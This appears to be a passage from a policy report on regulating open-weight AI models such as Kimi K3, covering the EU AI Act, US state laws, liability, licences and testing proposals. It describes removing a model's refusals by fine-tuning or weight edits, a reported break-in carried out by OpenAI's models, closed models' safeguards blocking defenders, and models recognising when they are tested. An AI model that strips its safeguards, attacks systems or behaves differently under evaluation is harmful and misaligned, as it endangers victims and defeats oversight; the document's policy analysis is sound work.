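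Stopping commercial hosting would probably have a larger effect, because most users of K3 lack the hardware to run it themselves. Moonshot could close its own service to Europeans. It might also be able to end its agreements with large hosts, depending on terms that are not public. Smaller hosts already have the weights and need no agreement, so Moonshot could do little to stop them. The Commission would have to rely on whatever duties the law places on the hosts. If all the hosts stopped, most ordinary users in Europe would lose access, including businesses that had done nothing wrong.

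Such a request cannot ensure that private copies are deleted. A European bank that runs K3 on its own machines might delete it if Moonshot or the Commission asked. A hobbyist's copy would fall outside the Act's definition of a recall, which covers systems supplied to "deployers", a term that excludes personal, non-professional use. A criminal would ignore the request, and anyone outside the EU could do the same. The emergency orders in the American FRONTIER Act would have the same weakness.

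These limits are severe for dangerous capabilities. Recalling 99% of the copies of a faulty toy would prevent most of the injuries, because each toy can hurt only the child who has it. Removing 99% of the copies of a model would reduce the risk of a biological attack by much less, because the few people planning one would be the least likely to give up their copies. It would do more to prevent casual misuse, such as fraud by people who depend on a commercial host.

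The power to restrict supply is therefore most useful before the weights are published. A model that a company already sells in the EU through its own servers is on the market, so the Commission could arguably ask the company to keep the weights private. It could not have done so with K3, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, six days after Moonshot published the weights. If Moonshot again published a successor's weights eleven days after putting the model on sale, the Commission would have only those eleven days to notice a problem, gather evidence and make its request. It would have a better chance of acting in time if it received the developer's test results before the model went on sale.

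Some researchers hope to make recall possible by encrypting weights so that a model runs only after authorised decryption. A developer could then disable a copy by refusing authorisation. Tse and colleagues say nobody has demonstrated this at the scale of a frontier model. Such a scheme would also remove one of the main reasons for choosing an open model, which is that the provider cannot switch it off.

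## Who can be held responsible for foreign releases, modified copies and hosted copies

Once a developer has published a model, other people can modify it and host it anywhere in the world. Moonshot published Kimi K3 on the website Hugging Face, according to The Decoder. Suppose a programmer in Canada downloads the model, trains it to stop refusing requests, and posts the modified version on the same site. A small Irish company sells access to that version, and one of its customers uses it to shut down a French hospital's computers. The customer has committed a crime but may be impossible to find. Laws on frontier AI put most of their duties on Moonshot, which is based in China, and few on anyone else.

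| Party | EU rules | California, New York and Illinois frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Full AI Act duties if the model has systemic risk | Duties only above 10^26 FLOP |
| Modifier | Usually no duties for the model | None, unless it uses that much compute itself |
| Repository | Must deal with reports of illegal content | None |
| Company that runs the model | Duties for any AI system it builds on the model | None |

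### Developers with no local office

The EU AI Act requires a foreign developer to appoint a representative in the EU, in writing, before it places a model on the EU market (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) explains that authorities can deal with the representative in addition to the developer or instead of the developer, and can demand documents from the representative.

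The Act's fines for general-purpose models apply to providers, so the Commission could not make the representative pay Moonshot's fine. A representative that thinks the developer is breaking the rules must resign and tell the AI Office. This would warn the Commission of a problem but leave it without a local contact.

Collecting a fine from a company with no assets in the EU would be difficult, because courts generally refuse to enforce another country's penalties. The Commission has more influence over a developer that wants European customers. Moonshot sells access to K3 and seeks agreements with large hosts, so it has much more business to lose than a laboratory that only posts free files.

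The Commission can learn some things about a model without the developer's help. Its research centre is testing Chinese open-weight models on its own secure computers and has not asked the developers for special access, according to LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Politico's reporting. The testing is comparative research rather than an investigation, and it could reveal dangerous capabilities. The Commission would still need a developer's records to establish how much compute the developer used or what tests it ran.

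A developer might try to avoid the Act by keeping its model off the EU market. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) discusses this as one of several ways to comply with the letter of the Act while defeating its purpose. The paper cites estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, which gives companies a motive, but it reports little evidence of such avoidance so far.

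Under the European Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU and another company nevertheless builds the model into a product it sells there, that company becomes the model's provider. It then takes on the provider's duties, though it may know little about how the developer trained the model. Meta's Llama 4 licence withholds rights to the model from people and companies based in the EU, but lets them use products that contain it. That exclusion may not be clear enough to shift the duties away from Meta.

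The American state laws do not require a local representative. To sue a foreign developer, a state must first persuade the court that it has jurisdiction over the company. Under the US Constitution, this generally means showing that the company directed its activity at the state. Posting a file that anyone in the world can download is weak evidence of this, while selling access to Californian customers is much stronger evidence. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), a federal appeals court allowed a Californian's privacy claim against the Canadian company Shopify to proceed, even though Shopify had not singled out California from other states. The ruling helps a state sue a company that does business online there, but the case was not about free downloads.

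Even if the court accepts the case, the state has to deliver legal papers through China's justice ministry and then find assets to collect a penalty from. Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53 (Kilpatrick Townsend, 2025), so a victim could not bring that case instead. This problem has hardly arisen yet, because leading Chinese models have been too small for the law to cover. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's latest models were below the compute threshold, although American government tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

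### The EU's one-third rule for modifiers

Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

If the modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for other general-purpose models.

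Most fine-tuning uses far less. The formula from the earlier estimates (six times the active weights times the training tokens) gives the compute for fine-tuning a model with 50 billion active weights on one billion tokens:

6 × (50 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^9) = 3 × 10^20 FLOP

That is about 1/11,000 of the fallback threshold for a model with systemic risk. The modifier would need 11 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. Even the lower fallback threshold is about 110 times the size of this modification.

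For K3, which has 104.2 billion active weights, the same fine-tuning would take about 6.3 × 10^20 FLOP. The threshold depends on facts that Moonshot has not published:

| Basis for the threshold | Threshold | Fine-tuning tokens needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| A third of K3's compute, if Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 10 trillion |
| Fallback, if K3 has systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 5.3 trillion |
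| Fallback, if K3 does not have systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 53 billion |

Oddly, the fallback sets a stricter threshold for changes to a less regulated model. A modifier who cannot estimate K3's compute becomes a provider after using 53 billion tokens if K3 is just below the line for systemic risk, but can use a hundred times as many if K3 is just above it.

None of these thresholds would affect the Canadian programmer. Removing a model's refusals can take far fewer than a billion tokens, and some techniques edit the weights directly without training. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that the modifications posing the greatest safety risk therefore go unregulated. It cites an experiment in which ten harmful examples were enough to weaken the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model, for less than $0.20. The experiment used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so OpenAI could have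 screened the examples or closed the account, but nobody can do either when the modifier has the weights.

The Commission measures compute because a large amount of further training will probably change a model significantly, and because developers can check a number more easily than a general description. It also wanted to treat large and small models equally, since the same training data takes more compute on a larger model. These are good reasons to assume that a large modification matters, but a small one can also be harmful if it removes the refusals that keep people from using a dangerous ability the model already has.

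The one-third figure is only indicative, so the European Commission could still argue that removing safeguards significantly changes a model's systemic risk. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed the one-third figure. A modifier could reasonably rely on that. The programmer might have another defence, because the Act's definition of placing a model on the market requires commercial activity, and a hobbyist's free upload may not count.

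The guidelines leave the original developer with some responsibility for small modifications. One reason they give for putting duties on people who make large modifications is that the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen how such changes would affect systemic risk. This implies that a developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones. If K3 has systemic risk, Moonshot should have considered before publication what people could do with a copy that never refuses requests. But the programmer who posts that copy has no duty to test it or report incidents involving it.

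A modifier that exceeds the threshold has limited duties if the model has no systemic risk. It must document its changes and the new training data and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there, unless the open-source exemption applies. If the original model has systemic risk, so does the modified version, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the full safety duties.

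Separate rules apply when someone changes an AI system rather than a model. If the change makes the system high-risk, whoever made the change may become the system's provider, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). A company that turned a K3 chatbot into a tool for screening job applicants could become a provider this way without training the model. But the high-risk duties do not apply yet, and the list of high-risk uses does not include cyberattack.

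### Modifiers under the state laws

California's SB 53 counts both the original training run and later fine-tuning when measuring the computing power used to train a model. But it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to exceed the threshold in training the model. Someone who adds 3 × 10^20 FLOP to another developer's model does not meet that definition, even if the original run took 2 × 10^26. *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2025) likewise describes most of the law's duties as applying to companies that train frontier models.

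New York and Illinois reuse much of California's wording, so courts there would probably reach the same result. The three laws also don't make the original developer responsible for other people's versions, although California's vetoed SB 1047 would often have done so. An altered copy of an American frontier model could therefore circulate without these laws requiring anyone to test it.

### Model repositories

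A repository is not the provider of the models others upload, but it has duties under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries. It must let anyone report illegal content, decide on those reports, and tell the uploader why it removed something. If it knows that content is illegal and leaves it up, it can lose its protection from liability. It does not have to monitor everything people upload.

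These duties apply only to illegal content, and a model's weights are not illegal merely because the model does not refuse harmful requests or could help with a cyberattack. If the French hospital reported the altered K3, Hugging Face could probably leave it up without breaching the DSA. A model designed to produce child sexual abuse material would be a much clearer case for removal. The DSA would be more useful against dangerous models if another law made it illegal to distribute them.

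Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce systemic risks from their services. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation of X over sexual images produced with its Grok tool, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). That case concerns images on a very large social network, so it is a poor guide to how the law treats a repository that stores weights.

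A repository can remove more than the law requires. In 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an internet forum notorious for hate speech. Hugging Face can act quickly under its own rules, without proving a crime, but it can change those rules or apply them inconsistently. An uploader can also move to another site.

### Companies that run models for customers

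A company that hosts K3 can see its customers' requests and close their accounts, which Moonshot cannot do for copies outside its control. But the host does not become the model's provider if it only sells access to a model that Moonshot has already placed on the EU market. The Act's duties for distributors do not cover the host either, because they apply only to AI systems. If the host built its own chatbot on K3, it would have duties such as telling users that they were dealing with an AI. A national authority would normally enforce these duties, since the AI Office supervises systems mainly when the same company provides both the system and the model, according to Mondaq.

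China's Interim Measures put more responsibility on hosts that serve the Chinese public. They show that a law can regulate the company running a model without making it responsible for the model's original training.

In the EU and the United States, controls on misuse therefore depend heavily on contracts. Three days after K3's weights were released, the hosting company Fireworks AI was offering the model to Microsoft's cloud customers, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). Large cloud companies usually forbid customers to use their services for cyberattacks and reserve the right to suspend customers who do. In an arrangement like this, either Fireworks or Microsoft may be able to act against a customer who misuses the model.

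These contracts are useful against customers whose misuse a host notices, but they do not necessarily require the host to look for misuse or report it to Moonshot. A victim normally cannot enforce them. Some hosts are also less careful than others, and the criminal in the hospital example could choose the Irish company because it asked no questions. A customer that rents bare servers and runs K3 on them is harder to supervise, because the cloud company may see only that the machines are busy.

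### Liability after harm

Victims may be able to claim compensation even if nobody has broken a law on frontier AI. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It therefore does not cover Moonshot's July release of K3, but it could cover a product that someone later builds on the model. For K3 itself, victims would have to rely on older law, and whether that law treats software as a product is disputed.

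The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This exclusion could cover a volunteer who posts a model for free, but probably not a company that publishes weights to win customers. K3's restrictive licence would make the exclusion even harder to claim. The exclusion also does not protect a business that puts a volunteer's free software into its own commercial product. If the Irish company had launched its service in 2027 under its own brand, it could be liable for the altered model as the manufacturer.

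The Directive may also cover modifiers whom the AI Act does not. A person who substantially modifies a product and supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer. A change can be substantial because it increases the risk, even if it took little compute. The one-third rule is no defence, because the European Commission expressly excludes liability law from its guidelines on the AI Act. However, a change that the original manufacturer foresaw in its risk assessment may not count as substantial, so a modifier could argue that Moonshot had foreseen people removing the model's refusals.

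Liability under the Directive falls mainly on manufacturers, and the victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm. Gomes is therefore too broad in listing the Directive as a source of liability for companies that deploy models without their safeguards. Only individuals can claim, for losses such as injury or damage to private property. A patient injured in the hospital attack might have a claim, but the hospital could not recover its own losses this way. The patient would also have to persuade a court that a model that did what the criminal wanted was defective.

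When a manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can claim against its importer or, in some cases, its authorised representative. A representative appointed under the AI Act might meet the Directive's definition of an authorised representative, which would give victims a defendant in the EU. That liability might also make representatives expensive to hire, or leave victims suing a small firm with few assets.

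In the United States, a victim who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the harm. A developer would argue that the criminal who used the model caused the harm, not the release. That defence is weaker if the crime was foreseeable, for example because the developer's own tests had shown that a fine-tuned copy could shut down a hospital network. Testing can therefore create evidence against a developer, although releasing a powerful model untested would also look careless.

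No American court appears to have decided whether the developer of an open-weight model is liable for what someone does with an altered copy. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, but that company ran the chatbot itself. Hosts may also have a defence under Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from many claims over other people's content. It probably helps a repository that stores someone else's weights more than it helps a company whose servers generate a harmful answer.

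A victim who sues a developer in China faces the same problems of jurisdiction and collection that a state would. Whoever modified the model may be anonymous or have no money. So victims are likely to sue the host, which is often the nearest company with assets, even if it had the least influence over what the model could do.

### Whether licences fill the gap

A licence can forbid dangerous uses and require anyone who passes the model on to impose the same terms. But K3's conditions mainly concern large hosts and branding, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. The Canadian programmer could remove the model's refusals without breaching the hosting or branding conditions. A marketplace that only relays requests to models hosted elsewhere does not need an agreement with Moonshot.

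Stricter licence terms would still depend on the developer to enforce them. A regulator or victim usually cannot sue under a licence, and the developer may have no commercial reason to pursue someone who caused harm without costing it any revenue. Its claim may also be uncertain, because courts have not settled whether copyright protects weights, which are numbers that a computer generates. Without copyright, the developer would need to show that the person had agreed to a contract, and someone who got the file from a stranger may never have agreed to one. Özcan and colleagues give the alleged Chinese military use of Meta's models as an example of how little a licence may achieve.

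Licences work better against companies that need a continuing relationship with the developer. Moonshot could use its agreements with large hosts to require them to monitor for misuse, suspend dangerous customers and report serious incidents. It could enforce those terms by ending an agreement, although it would lose revenue. The terms of these agreements are not public, so it is unclear whether Moonshot requires any of this. A host with less than $20 million in annual revenue, like the Irish company, would not need an agreement.

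## Why lawmakers have left open weights lightly covered

Some of the gaps are accidental. Kimi K3 probably falls outside the American state laws because their compute threshold is high, so legislators did not have to decide to exempt open models. Other gaps are deliberate. The EU exempts qualifying open models from some of its paperwork, and the White House's voluntary tests reportedly exclude open-weight models.

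People who want light rules for open models mostly cite their benefits, the lack of evidence that they add much danger, and competition from abroad. The strength of these arguments depends on the rule. A ban would destroy the benefits, and nobody could obey a duty to recall every copy, but neither point is much of an objection to requiring developers to test very capable models before publishing them.

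### What open models are good for

Open weights give users privacy and control, make some safety research possible, and let companies and universities build on an advanced model without training one. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, adds that open weights reduce the market power of a few large developers.

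These are good reasons not to ban open models, but weaker reasons not to test the most capable ones, because a model that passed would still be free to download and most users do not need a frontier model. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restrictions, itself recommends keeping frontier-scale models for "genuine frontier problems" and using smaller, specialised ones for everything else.

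Local control became a more pressing argument for open weights in June 2026. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that Anthropic withdrew its two strongest models after a government order, and that OpenAI then agreed to let the government approve every customer for GPT-5.6. A company running an open model on its own machines would have been unaffected. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. Most of that period came before the restrictions, so the rising cost of closed models may explain more of the fall.

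Gomes makes a similar argument on behalf of poorer countries. Only 30 countries have public cloud centres with the specialised chips that advanced AI needs, and the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters. Governments elsewhere can download a small open model and adapt it to run on ordinary servers. But such a model would normally be far below any threshold for frontier models, so a rule limited to frontier models would not stop governments from using it.

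The best-documented example of defensive use is Hugging Face's investigation of a July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models. Its staff had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. They first tried closed models, which Fortune (2026) identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The staff then ran Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 on their own machines. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no attack data or credentials left the company's systems. OpenAI confirmed that Hugging Face was already investigating with open models when the two companies made contact.

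The incident undermines the idea that closed models are safe by default, since closed models carried out the attack. It is weaker evidence on whether open models need testing. A testing rule would have kept Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 only if that model had failed. Closed developers could also relax their safeguards for vetted defenders, though the defenders would still have to send them sensitive data. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

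The letter's signatories go further and argue that defenders need models as capable as those the attackers use. But publishing a model gives it to attackers too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks wide access is at least as likely to favour attackers, especially in biology. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years. Even in cyber defence, attackers can have a temporary advantage, as GLM-5.3's working attacks on Firefox showed.

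### Marginal risk and the 2024 NTIA report

A model that gives dangerous advice adds little risk if people can find the same advice through a web search. Researchers at Stanford and Princeton centred a December 2023 policy brief on this idea, known as marginal risk. They asked how much danger an open release adds beyond that already posed by closed models and older technology, and found little evidence of added danger compared with the alarm in political debate, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*.

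NTIA based its 2024 report on the same idea. It counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

1. The risk is greater when the model's weights are public than when they are closed.
2. It is greater than the risk from smaller AI models or from other technology, such as search engines.
3. It comes from future releases and exceeds the risk from open models that people can already download.

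In July 2024 NTIA found that no model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. It called the added risk of cyberattack unclear. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions but did not rule them out for the future, and it recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act, including by restricting access. An NTIA fact sheet (2024) said the advice against restrictions applied to "currently available systems".

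Those systems are now more than two years old, and Kimi K3's test results show that the finding on cyberattacks is out of date. There is less public evidence about biological weapons. OpenAI's 2025 test of gpt-oss was fairly reassuring, but stronger open models have appeared since.

The report's method has held up better than its findings. NTIA suggested treating the abilities of leading closed models as an early warning, because open models would probably match them within "months or years". The delay is now months. By that reasoning, when the cyber abilities of two closed models jumped in April 2026, it was time to start preparing for open models with similar skills.

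NTIA's report also recommended monitoring, which the government has mostly not done. President Trump revoked the order that made developers report large training runs, and his administration's tests reportedly exempt open models. A government that cites the report as a reason to leave open models alone should also do the monitoring. NTIA also proposed compulsory audits and disclosures "if appropriate", so mandatory testing is compatible with its advice.

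The evidence is incomplete. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is still unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones. Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations do not systematically compare a new model with existing tools, and that frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. This uncertainty is a reason to hesitate before banning anything, but a poor reason not to require tests, because it will continue without them. NTIA warned that evidence of a danger might appear only after a developer had released the model.

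NTIA's third condition also has the same weakness as OpenAI's comparison with existing open models, because small increases can add up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns of this. NTIA partly anticipated the problem and said that the existence of one unsafe model did not make it wise to distribute another.

Tse and colleagues would reserve the most intensive checks for open models that outperform the best closed models. That threshold is too high, because an open model could be slightly behind the best closed ones and still be the first to offer a dangerous ability without a company monitoring its use.

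### Whether domestic rules would only help foreign models

Many of the best open models are Chinese, so American rules could burden American companies without making those models less available. The letter's signatories warn that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas". David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, complained in July that American models refused security work that Chinese models would do. He saw "no reason to limit American models" on such tasks, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

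That month, some American officials were considering banning US companies from using Chinese open models. Nearly 200 startups wrote to the president to oppose this, arguing that a ban would raise their costs and strengthen a few dominant American providers. Anthropic's Amodei also opposes a ban, because legitimate American businesses are not the people most likely to misuse a model. He and the startups are probably right to oppose it.

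A testing rule need not favour foreign developers in the domestic market. It could apply to any sufficiently capable model that a company offers in the country, as the EU's duties do, and large hosts would have good reason to avoid models whose developers had ignored it. An American developer competing abroad would still bear the cost of testing, which a Chinese rival might not, but that cost would be small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

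The rule still could not stop a laboratory in another country from publishing a dangerous model. If that laboratory were about to do so, blocking an American release would achieve little. If it were a year behind, blocking the release would give people a year to prepare defences. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly thinks export law can still reduce the risks if governments apply it at the right chokepoints.

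Political rivalry makes governments reluctant to be the first to restrict open models. Fortune (2026) observed that Xi Jinping and the American companies were making the same case for openness in the same month. But China's proposed export controls and DeepSeek's release policy suggest that China has its own reasons for caution. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos are risky, China will not want them to be open either.

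In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes argues that restricting open models without offering an alternative could make matters worse, because people may turn to informal copies or to providers outside Western rules, where their activity is harder to audit. Gomes compares weights to strong encryption software, which the US government failed to contain in the 1990s because people could copy the code.

Much of the paper's evidence that people evade controls comes from rules on chips and chatbots, not limits on publishing weights. It cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The comparison with encryption is also weaker for controls applied before weights are published than for controls applied afterwards. Many programmers could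 write encryption software, but few companies can train a frontier model, so a government would have far fewer developers to supervise. Gomes accepts that access limits can reduce real risks, and argues only that other harms may cancel out the gain.

Gomes would put more of the controls in the chips that train and run models. Chips would keep a signed record of large training runs and regularly prove that they complied with the rules. The most capable models would run only on particular verified machines. But then not everyone could download and run them, so for frontier models the plan would end much of the openness that Gomes defends. Gomes acknowledges that older chips would remain outside the system for years, and that governments could abuse the controls to shut down legitimate work.

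### The July 2026 letter and the companies behind it

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published the open letter on 24 July. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) credits Microsoft with organising it. Four days earlier, the press had reported that the Trump administration was reviving plans to ban Chinese models (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*), but the letter does not mention China.

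The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They ask for more computing power for startups and researchers, as well as shared datasets and evaluation tools, and they oppose "premature restrictions". They don't mention mandatory testing before release, and they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard suits a product whose maker can fix it after the first accident, but for a published model it could mean waiting until dangerous copies were already in circulation.

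The letter's first 25 signatories were Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell Technologies, Palantir, CrowdStrike, ServiceNow, Box, Telnyx, Replit, Perplexity, Mariana Minerals, Mistral, Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, Reflection, Hugging Face, Arena, the Linux Foundation, Mozilla, the American Innovators Network, and the investors Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital and Y Combinator. OpenAI and Google joined within days. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a later copy of the letter, reports more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Amazon and SpaceX. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign.

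Companies on both sides have money at stake, as ComplexDiscovery, Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* and The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* point out:

| Company | Signed | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | First day | Sells chips to the many companies that run open models |
| Meta | First day | Its open Llama models undercut closed rivals without hurting its advertising business |
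| Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | First day | Fund startups that cannot afford the best closed models |
| Google | Within days | Sells closed models, but also publishes open ones and sells access to them |
| OpenAI | Within days | Sells closed models, which cheaper open models undercut |
| Anthropic | No | Sells closed models, which cheaper open models undercut |

OpenAI's position is the hardest to interpret. It signed the letter, but The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models. Amodei says Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. The report and his statement could both be true, because restricting certain Chinese models is much narrower than banning open weights.

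The EU, California and New York had already passed their main rules before the letter, so it accounts for little of current law. Eleven days after the letter, the White House told companies how its tests would work, reportedly with an exemption for open models. The timing suggests that the letter may have influenced the White House, but no public evidence shows that it caused the exemption.

### The case for testing open and closed models alike

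Amodei replied to the letter on 27 July. His main worry is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the United States has, and he says open weights are irrelevant to this. He would respond with tighter controls on chips and action against large-scale distillation.

His second worry is that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will behave dangerously. He thinks open models may pose a higher risk of this than closed ones. He calls for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed, and welcomes industry proposals to exempt weaker ones. He accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest.

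His post does not say what should happen when a model fails. The developer of a closed model could add filters and try again, but an open-weight developer would have to remove the danger from the weights, which is difficult, or not publish them. For some models, a binding test would therefore amount to a ban on open release. That may well be justified, but supporters of testing should acknowledge this effect, because "no blanket ban" can sound more permissive than it is.

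Anthropic would benefit from this difference because its models could pass the tests with safeguards that an open rival cannot rely on. The Hindustan Times complains more broadly that Amodei's remedies favour companies that already have the most computing power. His commercial interest is a good reason not to let Anthropic design the tests, but he could still be right about the risk.

In discussing the FRONTIER Act, thezvi argues that no bill can both guarantee open release and deal with catastrophic risks. A hypothetical law supports this point. Suppose it banned companies from offering models that could help someone make a biological weapon, but exempted open weights. A company with such a model could comply by publishing the weights, which would put the public in more danger than selling access through a monitored service. The law firm Mishcon de Reya concludes, more moderately, that regulation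 should depend on a model's capability and which controls are enforceable, not on openness alone.

thezvi's argument is convincing against an exemption that covers every safety duty at every level of capability. It does not count against the EU's exemption, which ends when a model carries systemic risk. Nor does it justify giving open-weight developers duties they cannot perform, such as shutting down other people's copies. A law could leave those out and still require the developer to test the model before publishing it.

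## Proposals for closing the gaps

Most proposals for open-weight models call for testing a model before its developer publishes the weights. They differ mainly in who could stop the release if the model failed. The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai has the most suitable test, but developers can ignore it. A proposal to extend US government review to open models would make the result binding, but is less specific about what the test should measure. Other proposals would reward American companies for publishing safe models. None of these proposals could stop a laboratory in a country that does not take part.

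### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues want a model's openness to depend on how safe its developer can show it to be. Government institutes such as AISI would set the risk thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields like biosecurity. The developer would then present a safety case, which consists of precise claims about the model, the evidence for them, and an argument connecting the two. The outcome would determine who gets access:

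| Outcome | Access |
|---|---|
| Below the risk thresholds | Anyone can download the weights |
| Above a threshold, but with clear scientific benefit | Approved researchers download the weights, or use the model in a "sandbox" that keeps the weights hidden |
| Unsafe under any of these arrangements | No release |

The middle tier is modeled on medical databases such as the UK Biobank, which let only approved researchers see the data. The comparison is imperfect because one researcher who leaked the weights would make the model permanently available to everyone. A sandbox is safer, but it would rule out some safety research that requires the weights.

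Özcan and colleagues give an example of why common thresholds are needed. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might significantly help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, whose weights anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but no common standard required DeepSeek to test whether it was.

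The proposal does not say where the thresholds should be, and experts may struggle to agree. Özcan and colleagues describe two 2025 reports on AI and biological weapons, one by the US National Academies and one by RAND. Both concluded that making such a weapon still took substantial expertise. But the National Academies mainly studied specialised design tools, while RAND studied general language models and was much more alarmed. An institute that relied on only one report might set a very different threshold than if it had relied on the other.

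The scheme would also have no legal force at first. In their opinion article, Özcan and colleagues expect it to develop from voluntary efforts into binding law. Until then, a developer could publish a model even if it belonged in the lowest tier.

The main objection is that developers may be unable to prove a new model safe, so the scheme could hold open models back indefinitely. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* opposes such caution but concedes that a frontier model's risks may be unfamiliar. That is a good reason to delay a release while people learn the dangers from closed models of similar ability. An indefinite delay is harder to justify, so the institutes would need to state what evidence would be enough to allow a release.

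### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

The framework by Tse and colleagues, published in November 2026, is a more detailed procedure that a developer could follow by itself. It has six stages:

1. Risk identification: list the ways people could misuse the model or cause accidents with it.
2. Risk thresholds: decide which outcomes are unacceptable.
3. Risk analysis: test what the model and altered versions of it can do.
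4. Risk evaluation: place the model in a green, yellow or red zone.
5. Risk mitigation: reduce the risks, mostly before release.
6. Risk governance: assign responsibility and keep checking that the process works.

The second stage uses "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings, both from a companion framework for frontier models in general. The developer then decides how large a margin of safety to leave by considering four things:

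- the deployment environment (E), meaning where people will run the model and who can oversee them;
- the threat source (T), which ranges from ordinary users with published jailbreaks to teams with resources like the developer's own;
- the enabling capability (C), meaning what a well-resourced group could make the model do;
- societal resilience (R), meaning how well a society could withstand the harm and recover from it.

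A model crosses the threshold when E, T and C together exceed what R can absorb. The framework assigns no numbers, so deciding when this happens requires judgement. Publishing the weights increases E and T even if the model stays the same, so an open model should trigger precautions at a lower level of capability than a closed one. The framework does not specify how much lower.

Because the framework includes resilience, the right decision can change over time. A model that finds flaws in browsers is less dangerous once browser makers have fixed those flaws, so a developer could wait for the fixes before publishing. But the framework refers to "the receiving society", and a published model reaches every society at once. A bank may have installed the fixes while a hospital in a poorer country has not. A cautious developer would have to consider the least prepared places, which could delay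 a release for years.

For the tests, the developer should attack its own model in the ways an outsider might, for example by fine-tuning it, editing its weights or merging it with other models. Auditors should have full access. The zone then determines the decision:

| Zone | Decision |
|---|---|
| Green | Publish the weights, if both the original and likely altered versions pose an acceptable risk |
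| Yellow | Restrict or stage the release, for example by selling hosted access while evaluating whether to publish |
| Red | Suspend the release and re-evaluate |

If a developer publishes a model and then discovers that it belongs in the red zone, the framework offers only what it calls "ecosystem-level responses".

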